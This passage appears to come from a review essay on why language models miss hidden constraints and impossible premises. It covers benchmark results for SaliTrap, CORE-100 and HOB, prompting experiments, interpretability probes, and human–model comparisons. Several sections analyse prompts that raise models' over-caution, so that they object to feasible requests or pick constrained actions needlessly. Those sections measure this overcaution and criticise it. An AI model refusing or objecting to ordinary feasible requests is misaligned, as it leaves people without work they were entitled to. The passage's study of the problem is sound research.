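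An answer can therefore warn the user and still count as a failure. Suppose the person with the tokens asks how much the shopping will cost after a discount. It seems useful to reply that the supermarket won't take tokens and that the bill would be 250 yuan in cash, but under its instructions the judge could still class this reply as sycophantic compliance.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. The last column of this table is a recalculation from their published rates.

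| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Published compliance index | Complied, as a share of complied and avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 68.2% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 51.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 70.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 67.7% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 86.2% | 62% |
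| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 81.8% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 48.0% | 40% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 63.8% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 78.2% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 66.8% | 70% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 66.4% | 73% |

These rates don't show how common the error is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that caused failures. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns answering the candidate requests. If one of them passed, a model rewrote the request to make the trap less obvious. The final selection favoured requests that had caused the worst failures. This puts those four models at a disadvantage against the other eight, although two of the four still came first and second.

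The models' success also depended on the type of trap. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 63% of the rule mismatches but only 30% of the missing prerequisites, the type most like the car wash question. GPT-5.5 did better on the missing prerequisites, avoiding 53% of them and 46% of the rule mismatches.

Models avoided fewer traps in requests that contained more numbers, including within each of the four types. But requests with more numbers may also have longer or more complicated stories. The distance sweeps are better evidence that a number can affect the answer, because they changed only the distance.

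### Noticing the trap and complying anyway

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time even after it had recognised a trap. That figure is their compliance index:

index = C / (C + H)

C is the number of answers in which the model noticed the trap early and complied, and H is the number in which it noticed the trap late. The formula leaves out every answer in which the model noticed the trap and avoided it, although those are the clearest cases of recognition. It therefore compares two kinds of failure and can't measure how often noticing the trap leads the model to avoid it.

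GLM-5.1 noticed and complied in 44.0% of its answers and avoided the trap in 27.1%. With the avoided traps in the denominator and the late ones left out, its compliance rate is

44.0 / (44.0 + 27.1) = 61.9%

The late ones were about 7% of its answers, judging from the index, and counting them too lowers this figure to 56%. The correction is larger for models that avoid more traps. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure falls from 53% to 20%, so when it identified a problem early, its answer usually took the problem into account.

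The published rates are also not quite consistent. GLM-5.1's avoided traps, early compliance and hard fails (28.6%) already add up to 99.7%, which leaves no room for the 7% of answers that noticed the trap late. The hard-fail rate probably includes those answers.

### Asking again without the task

To check whether models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers went back to the answers labelled as sycophantic compliance from four models. They asked about each of those traps again in three ways. One prompt repeated the request with a hint that its premise might be impossible. Another said outright that the request was a trap and asked the model to explain it. The last dropped the request altogether and asked only whether a statement about the trap was true. These are the shares of answers that became strict passes:

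| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Request with the trap revealed | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Statement alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Without the task, models nearly always gave the fact they had failed to act on. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the misleading request suppresses it.

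The experiment's evidence that models hold the missing knowledge is limited to answers in which the model had already pointed out the problem once, so its knowledge was hardly in doubt. The experiment did not repeat the questions that produced hard fails, where the model may more plausibly lack the knowledge. For DeepSeek R1, the repeated questions covered only about a fifth of its failures.

The last prompt also gives away the answer. It asks about a statement that already describes the impossibility, such as "a slotted spoon cannot hold water", so a model that agreed with every plausible statement would pass. A fairer test would ask separately whether a slotted spoon can carry water and whether a ladle can.

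In the car wash case, Jo followed each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed answers with the question "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without a structured prompt, the model corrected itself at least 95% of the time. That makes ignorance unlikely, but Jo acknowledges that the question is leading. Tang also attributes such errors to unused knowledge, citing models' 40% average on BrainBench's questions about physical constraints. These models very likely know what happens at a car wash, but a low score alone can't rule out ignorance.

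### Looking for the constraint inside the model

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the missing knowledge in the numbers that two open models compute while reading a question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether the hidden constraint applied. On scenarios not used in training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

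This suggests that both models represent the constraint. But the questions came from HOB, whose paired versions usually differ in more than the constraint, so the probe may have learned only to detect wording typical of the rewritten versions.

To try to change the answers, the researchers then ran each model on a version of the question that stated the constraint, copied the model's activations from one layer at the last token, and inserted them into a run on the ordinary version. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average log-odds of the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8. Inserting the same activations into a run on the version without the constraint lowered the log-odds of that version's right answer by only 0.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, inserting the activations had almost no effect on either version.

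They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't use it when deciding. For Qwen3-14B, the experiment shows that information about the constraint can change the answer, mostly in cases where it should. But that information came from a question that stated the constraint, so the model may not have worked out the constraint when it read the ordinary version. GPT-OSS-20B's result is harder to interpret, since copying numbers at several layers might have worked even though copying them at one layer didn't.

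Stating the constraint in the question also helps. On CORE-100, Li and colleagues added either a relevant clause, such as one saying that a couch is far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant one about its grey cover. Llama 4 Scout chose the right action 16 percentage points more often with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B 12 points more often. For seven of the ten models, the difference was 7 points or less, mainly because they already got most of these questions right. The relevant clause would help both a model that lacked the fact and one that knew it but failed to use it, so these gains don't show which problem a model had.

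### A structured prompt for the car wash question

A more useful prompt would help the model find the constraint without stating it. Jo tested one based on STAR, a method for preparing answers to job interview questions. The model had to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question 20 times under each of several system prompts. The second, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

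| Model | System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role as an adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR, facts and background notes | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 100 of 100 |
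| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside a long production prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

On Sonnet 4.5, STAR worked much better than the facts about the car. Jo credits the step in which the model names the task. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car needs to get there, driving is the natural continuation. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that was already going to recommend driving would also be more likely to mention the car.

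The perfect score on Sonnet 4.6 is weaker evidence for STAR. Jo didn't ask that model the question without a system prompt, so it may have recommended driving regardless.

The production prompt came from an interview coaching app and had over 60 lines. Jo argues that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model give its conclusion before it reasoned, so the reasoning couldn't inform the conclusion. In one separate trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

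That can't be the whole explanation, because Jo's software found no mention of the constraint anywhere in the 20 failures with the first profile. The full instruction, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", also doesn't require the model to put its conclusion first. The same prompt included instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning, and to speak as a job candidate. Jo didn't test these instructions separately.

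With the second profile, some replies gave the right answer without the right reason. Six replies recommended driving, but the software found only two of those that mentioned that the car had to be there. It found another five that mentioned this without clearly recommending driving. The software searched for set phrases, so it may have missed some mentions. Counting only right answers would have made STAR appear to have partly worked in all six replies that recommended driving.

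### Telling the model to check the premise

Wu and colleagues tested three short prompts on all of SaliTrap with GLM-5.1, which often noticed traps but complied anyway, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had many hard fails. The most effective prompt told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. Another told the model to judge the task feasible or infeasible as a separate first step. The third only warned that the question might contain a hidden impossible premise.

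| Prompt | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: hard fail | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided | DeepSeek V4 Pro: hard fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the prerequisites | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The gains are large, but the researchers' claim that prompting "substantially closes the gap" is too strong, because DeepSeek V4 Pro still avoided fewer than half of the traps with the best prompt. Hard fails almost disappeared in both models. In many of the remaining answers, the model probably raised the problem and then carried on with the task, as GLM-5.1 often did without such a prompt.

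Some of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge. The prerequisite prompt tells the model not to continue with an impossible task, and the verdict prompt tells it to stop. A model that used to give a warning and then a calculation would now give only the warning. Its score would change from a failure to a strict pass, even though it noticed the trap both times.

SaliTrap also includes no feasible tasks as controls. Every prompt warns the model that something may be wrong, and every task does have something wrong with it. A prompt that also made models object to ordinary requests would therefore score just as well.

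### Twelve comparisons on CORE-100

CORE-100 has the necessary controls. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models and measured the change in selectivity, which is how much more often a model picks the constrained action when the constraint applies than when it doesn't. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They preregistered these 12 comparisons. They tested a fourth prompt separately because it hints at the contrast being measured. In that prompt, they told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question is missing, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal.

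| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine the resource missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 registered comparisons was statistically significant. In that comparison, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from 0.843 to about 0.88. Because chance alone can easily produce one low p-value in 12 tests, the team used Holm's correction, which multiplies the lowest p-value by 12. This raised the p-value for DeepSeek R1's gain from 0.0032 to 0.038, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The next two lowest p-values were for losses of 0.056 and 0.044, and neither was significant after the correction.

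Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference on CORE-100. The instruction may have added little because the models used their default reasoning settings, and DeepSeek R1 always reasons at length. Thinking step by step had greatly reduced the effect of word order when the larger Qwen3 models compared rivers and cities, but those models otherwise had to answer briefly.

Li, Krishnan and Padman had earlier found much larger effects for the same kinds of prompt. In their study, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised over-activation in these four models by 0.40 to 0.64, whereas on CORE-100 the change was between −0.005 and +0.013. The gap could be due to the different questions or to a biased judge, since a language model graded the earlier answers but not the CORE-100 ones. The large increases are therefore poor evidence that prompting makes models cautious in general.

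### How extra caution can look like better reasoning

The prompt about a missing resource raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation from 12% of answers to 43%. Accuracy on questions with a constraint stayed at 96%, so a test without paired versions would have shown no change.

Accuracy was already so high there that it couldn't rise much. With a model that missed more constraints, the same push towards caution could have looked like a successful fix. Listing the conditions had a mild version of this effect on DeepSeek R1, which chose the constrained action 2.6 percentage points more often when the constraint applied, but also 3.6 points more often when it didn't.

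Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of the constrained action whether or not the question includes a constraint. If a model chose this action 96% of the time with the constraint and 12% without it, those rates would rise to about 98% and 27%. Its accuracy on the constrained questions would improve, but its selectivity would fall from 0.84 to 0.71.

A gain in selectivity isn't conclusive either. If a model starts at 50% with the constraint and 5% without it, the same push takes it to 73% and 13%, and its selectivity rises from 0.45 to 0.61. The constraint has no more influence on the log-odds than before. Selectivity rises because the push offsets the model's excessive bias towards the other action. To distinguish a uniform push from a stronger response to the constraint, researchers could compare the difference in log-odds between the paired versions, which a uniform push leaves unchanged.

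Overall scores on HOB can be misleading. With the prompt to list the conditions, the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten tries rose from 51% to 58%. But the share fell from 67% to 57% on the questions with a constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, so the overall gain came from the versions without a constraint. GPT-5.4 improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of question, as better reasoning should lead it to do, yet the same prompt lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. Li and colleagues can't say which of the many differences between the two benchmarks is responsible.

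### Tests that would settle each case

The gain Jo measured on Sonnet 4.5 probably reflects some better use of knowledge, because the model named the car as the thing to move in its correct answers with STAR. But the most similar prompt tested on CORE-100, which had models break down the goal, helped one model slightly and may have harmed another. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the STAR prompt with the gift card version of the question, where it should recommend walking, could help check this. CORE-100's 16 pairs with presence constraints would allow a broader test, since Sonnet 4.5 chose the constrained action in only 69% of the questions where the constraint applied. For Sonnet 4.6, the first step would be to ask the original question without any system prompt.

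The effect of the SaliTrap prompts could come more from a shifted default, because all three encourage suspicion and the test doesn't penalise it. Replacing the funnel in the sand request with a bucket would make the task possible without changing any numbers. A prompt that improves the use of knowledge should lead a model to object to the funnel but plan the trips with the bucket. The judge would also need to score separately whether a model raises the problem and whether it goes on to calculate.

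DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal is the only one here that has passed a paired test. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the constraint, and over-activation fell by 0.9 points, so a general push towards caution doesn't explain the gain. But the fall in over-activation is small enough to be chance, and the result comes from one wording of the prompt on 100 scenarios. Repeating the test on new minimal pairs with several wordings would show whether the prompt helps DeepSeek R1 in general.

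## Whether people make the same errors for the same reasons

Critics often take a silly mistake as evidence that a language model doesn't reason. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To reason about a situation is to use an abstract model of how the world works.
2. A system that uses such a model ignores details that make no difference to the answer.
3. Language models change their answers when such details change.
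4. Therefore, language models don't reason.

An abstract model represents a relation such as "north of" separately from the things it relates. If a city or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. Someone who gets this right for the city but wrong for the painting doesn't seem to have grasped the relation itself.

Plenty of evidence shows that irrelevant details sway language models. For example, swapping the names of two rivers can change which one a model calls longer. The argument that models therefore don't reason doesn't mention people, but those who make it usually assume that people reason and aren't swayed by such details. If people are swayed by them, the same premises imply that people don't reason either. Anyone who finds that absurd has to give up one of the first two premises.

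People don't always apply rules they know. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an experiment by Lupyan in which people could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones, but often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still called it "less even" than 400.

### Reasoning about believable things

Psychologists have known for decades that people reason better when a problem's content fits what they already believe. This is called a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested for this effect in people and in five language models, including GPT-3.5.

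One task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Most people notice that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. But if the second premise is that some people who read write essays, they often accept the equally invalid conclusion that some students write essays. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. In the new experiment, people and all five models were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable or invalid ones were unbelievable.

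Another task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but many people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. The models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models.

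The models' mistakes on this task weren't quite the same as people's. Models chose the two cards that the rule mentions less often than people did, and more often chose an irrelevant card, like the F. But this difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' probabilities. With another method, some models' errors looked more like people's.

In the easiest task, a comparison, participants completed a sentence beginning "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models mostly got this right, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy. The puddle question states that the usual sizes are reversed, whereas the sentences that misled GPT-3 in Kondo and colleagues' test only implied it.

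Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the similarity. Models might copy people's bad inferences from their training text. Or people and models might separately develop the same habit because it usually works, since most situations people meet and most sentences models have to predict are believable. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Everyday questions for people and models

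Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and models on less formal problems. They wrote 433 two-option questions about everyday scenarios, modelled on those in EWoK. The questions fall into 11 categories. Some give the situation and ask for the outcome, while others give the outcome and ask what must have led to it.

The main results come from 142 people, who answered 55 questions each, and 46 models, 42 of them with open weights. For the open models, the researchers measured the log-odds of the right option over the wrong one. People got 71% of the questions right, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did about as well. GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek R1 got 90%. The smaller Gemma 4 12B got 61%, but its results matched people's more closely than any other model's did.

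| Kind of question | People | Gemma 4 12B, average log-odds of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | +15.7 |
| An action doesn't change an object's state | 79% | +2.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | +12.0 |
| An action doesn't move an object | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front, behind, left and right of distant things | 75% | +4.5 |
| Front, behind, left and right of nearby things | 67% | +1.3 |
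| Compass directions of distant things | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions of nearby things | 58% | −7.3 |

People's accuracy and the model's log-odds had a correlation of 0.89 across the 22 combinations of category and form. Both people and the model tended to expect an action to have an effect even when it had none. In one scenario, a glass is on a table and Ali bumps a lamp, which shouldn't break the glass.

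The same kinds of questions were hard for people and the model, but the model did far worse on the hardest ones. On compass directions of nearby things, people were right more often than not, whereas the model's average log-odds correspond to odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

### Soup, stew and coffee

In one scenario, Ali turns on a stove with soup on it. Asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, 85% of people correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, only 31% chose "colder", the answer the researchers counted as right. But when the question said that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95% chose the table. People evidently know that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but most of them didn't use that knowledge when predicting the outcome.

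Gemma 3 27B, an older model in the same family, preferred the wrong answer in both forms of the table question. People also got the outcome wrong, but they got the cause right.

The researchers then wrote 96 questions in which only the object varied. When the object was coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma 4 12B's results on these questions had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's, much weaker than the match across whole categories.

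"Warmer" may not be an error. If a question mentions a stove, a listener may suppose that somebody is about to heat the stew on it. Coffee on a table is more likely to be a hot drink that is cooling. On this reading the object is relevant because it affects which situation is likely, and someone who knows kitchens well would take it into account. Soup that has already cooled to room temperature won't get warmer or colder, so neither option is strictly right.

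### North of a city or a painting

In the researchers' other main example, Ali turns around when something is north of him. They suggest that a city makes people think of a map, on which north stays fixed, while a painting makes them think of a room, where they use front and back. People did score 6 percentage points higher on compass questions about distant things than on those about nearby things.

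However, the two categories also contain different questions. Some of the questions about distant things ask whether Ali is getting closer to Milwaukee as he walks, and some in the nearby category ask only which way a person is facing. Some individual questions also don't fit the explanation. When the thing to the north was Milwaukee, 50% of people correctly said it would still be north of Ali after he turned around, compared with 65% when it was a box. Each question had only about 18 answers, so a gap this size in either direction could easily be chance.

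Another problem is that at least five of the questions printed in the appendix appear to have no right option or the wrong one marked as correct. In one, Milwaukee is south of Mark and Mark goes west, which puts him northwest of the city, but the options are northeast and southeast. In another, a painting to Ali's left moves further left, and the key says it ends up on his right, an answer only 30% of people chose. If people and a model both answer such a question sensibly, both are marked wrong and seem to have made the same mistake. Five questions out of 433 can't explain the correlation of 0.89, but they could affect comparisons of single questions.

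Even a careful answer key can treat a matter of opinion as a fact. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) had 2,046 people judge 4,407 supposedly commonsensical statements. Twelve of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. The paper also cites audits of commonsense tests in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. The human raters on CORE-100 did much better than 71%, but that test kept only questions on which people largely agreed.

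### Asking people again

People paid to answer online questions may not read them carefully. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, and then ran the test with a second group of 70 people (49 according to another part of the paper). Later in the session, they repeated questions that a person had got wrong and asked for a reason.

After a first wrong answer, the odds of a second were about 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 5.1). Random guessing would have left the odds unchanged. People's scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.60. The odds figure is hard to interpret because it requires a comparison with questions that people first got right, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. But people wrote justifications for their wrong answers, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

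Consistency doesn't show that an answer came from bad reasoning, though. Someone who assumed the soup was about to go on the stove would give the same answer twice and could justify it.

### Removing parts of the model

The researchers altered the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, to find out what produces the human-like answers. The paper often calls these heads neurons, although a head is larger than a neuron.

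They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed the structure and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". The other three changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a vase, and left the right answer the same. They then measured how much each head responded to either kind of change:

Δ = L(original) − L(original, with the head's activations from a variant)

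Here L is the log-odds of the right answer to the original question. A head is sensitive to content if copying in its activations from the vase question changes L a lot, and sensitive to structure if copying them from the "south" question does. The researchers averaged these changes over many questions and ranked the heads by the difference between their two scores. To save computing time, they estimated the effects from what each head adds directly to the model's output.

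Gemma 4 12B had heads of both kinds. Those most sensitive to content better predicted how many people would get a question right. With six or more heads of each kind, the content-sensitive heads explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in human accuracy than the other kind did. Accounting for category, question form and simple word statistics reduced this advantage to between 0.3 and 5 points.

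Next they switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. Removing content-sensitive heads left the correlation with human accuracy about 0.20 lower than removing the same number of structure-sensitive heads, and 0.21 lower than removing random ones. Averaged over 15 models, those gaps were 0.14 and 0.12. For Gemma 4 12B, on the 96 questions where only the object varied, they were 0.45 and 0.61. Removing structure-sensitive heads from this model lowered the correlation less than removing random heads.

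Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models answer like people because they match patterns, but they don't regard pattern matching as shallow. The earlier paper *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) found that models could turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", although nonsense had replaced the content words. Everyday problems are open-ended, and in their view a system that uses everything it knows about soup or paintings will often do better than one that ignores such details.

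The experiment shows that the content-sensitive heads contribute to the match with people. It is weaker evidence that pattern matching is the cause, because removing these heads also made the 15 models less accurate, and a damaged model would match people less well whatever the heads had been doing. Removing them lowered the models' average log-odds of the right answer by about 0.26 more than removing random heads did.

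Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may deprive later, more abstract parts of the model of their input. Even a model that handles "north of" in a perfectly abstract way has to represent which object is north of which, and needs some component that distinguishes a painting from a vase. A fairer test would compare the effects of removing these heads with those of removing random heads from the same layers, chosen to cause the same loss of accuracy.

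### The same errors from different causes

All of these interventions were on language models, not people, so the claim that people and models share a mechanism rests on the similarity of their answers. Different processes can produce the same answer. Language models train on text that people wrote, so they could reproduce people's errors without sharing their causes.

The best models also matched people less closely, because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the inside of those models, but they suggest that further training taught the models to form abstractions that suit the task, rather than making their knowledge more abstract in general. That guess is reasonable, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. DeepSeek R1 still had something in common with people, since it wrote longer reasoning for questions that more people got wrong.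 With question type and another model's results controlled for, human accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower for each doubling in the length of the reasoning.

Other tests have found clear differences. In *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, 147 people and four OpenAI models answered multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as whether a dropped ornament would break. On stories that needed a single inference, GPT-4o was about 3 percentage points less accurate than people overall, and the smaller models did worse. Compared with people, all four models did relatively worse on questions about what objects are for and what characters intend, and relatively better on questions about feelings. Irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of both models and people by about 2 percentage points.

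Kondo and colleagues' reversed sizes and Fascendini and colleagues' edited riddles also misled models far more often than people. So people share some of the models' errors, but people's mistakes on one test don't reliably predict whether they would make the models' mistakes on another.

### What a system knows and what it does

Those who argue that people have abstract world models can accept that people also make these errors. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a person's underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, how the person uses it on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

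*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends removing whatever might be hiding a competence and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers used a test that required only looking, babies stared longer at objects that floated in the air, as if surprised. The same approach can confirm a lack of competence. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar.

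Studdiford and Lupyan argue that the errors they found are too consistent to dismiss as lapses of performance. Consistency would rule out random slips, but limits on performance can also cause consistent errors. Firestone points out that people struggle with long sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, not because they don't know the grammar. Those sentences will be hard for most people every time. A limit on time or effort could similarly make people answer the soup question wrongly twice in a row. On the Wason task, people who took longer were more accurate, and only the slowest 15% did better than chance with the realistic rules. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can step back and see that they were wrong about the painting.

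If this defence works for people, it should work for language models too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers usually apply the distinction to models in only one direction. Researchers readily say that a model can answer correctly without being competent, but seldom that a competent model can answer wrongly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from models but overlook people's mistakes.

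Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide what a model can do, one of which is the way a question is asked. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models did worse when a test made extra demands, with the greatest effect in small models. For example, a model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" but fail when asked which sentence is better English.

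Too little computation can also cause errors. An experimental model was asked what was too big when someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but settled on the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it was given more rounds and nothing else was changed.

The third is interference, in which one process in a network blocks another. Some small networks trained on a form of addition learned a general method but kept getting new problems wrong until further training removed the answers they had memorized. Something similar may happen in a relevance failure, such as when a model recommends walking to the car wash.

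People can excuse any failure by saying that an obstacle hid the underlying competence, unless someone names the obstacle and tests what happens without it. Even then, people may disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter-sequence puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible, because people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the alphabet.

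Researchers could test the soup question the same way, by telling people and models that the soup is hot, that it stays on the table and that the stove is across the room. If people then nearly always answered "colder" and a model didn't, they would have given the same wrong answer to the original question for different reasons. If both improved, the unclear situation would be a more likely cause of the original errors than a missing model of the world.
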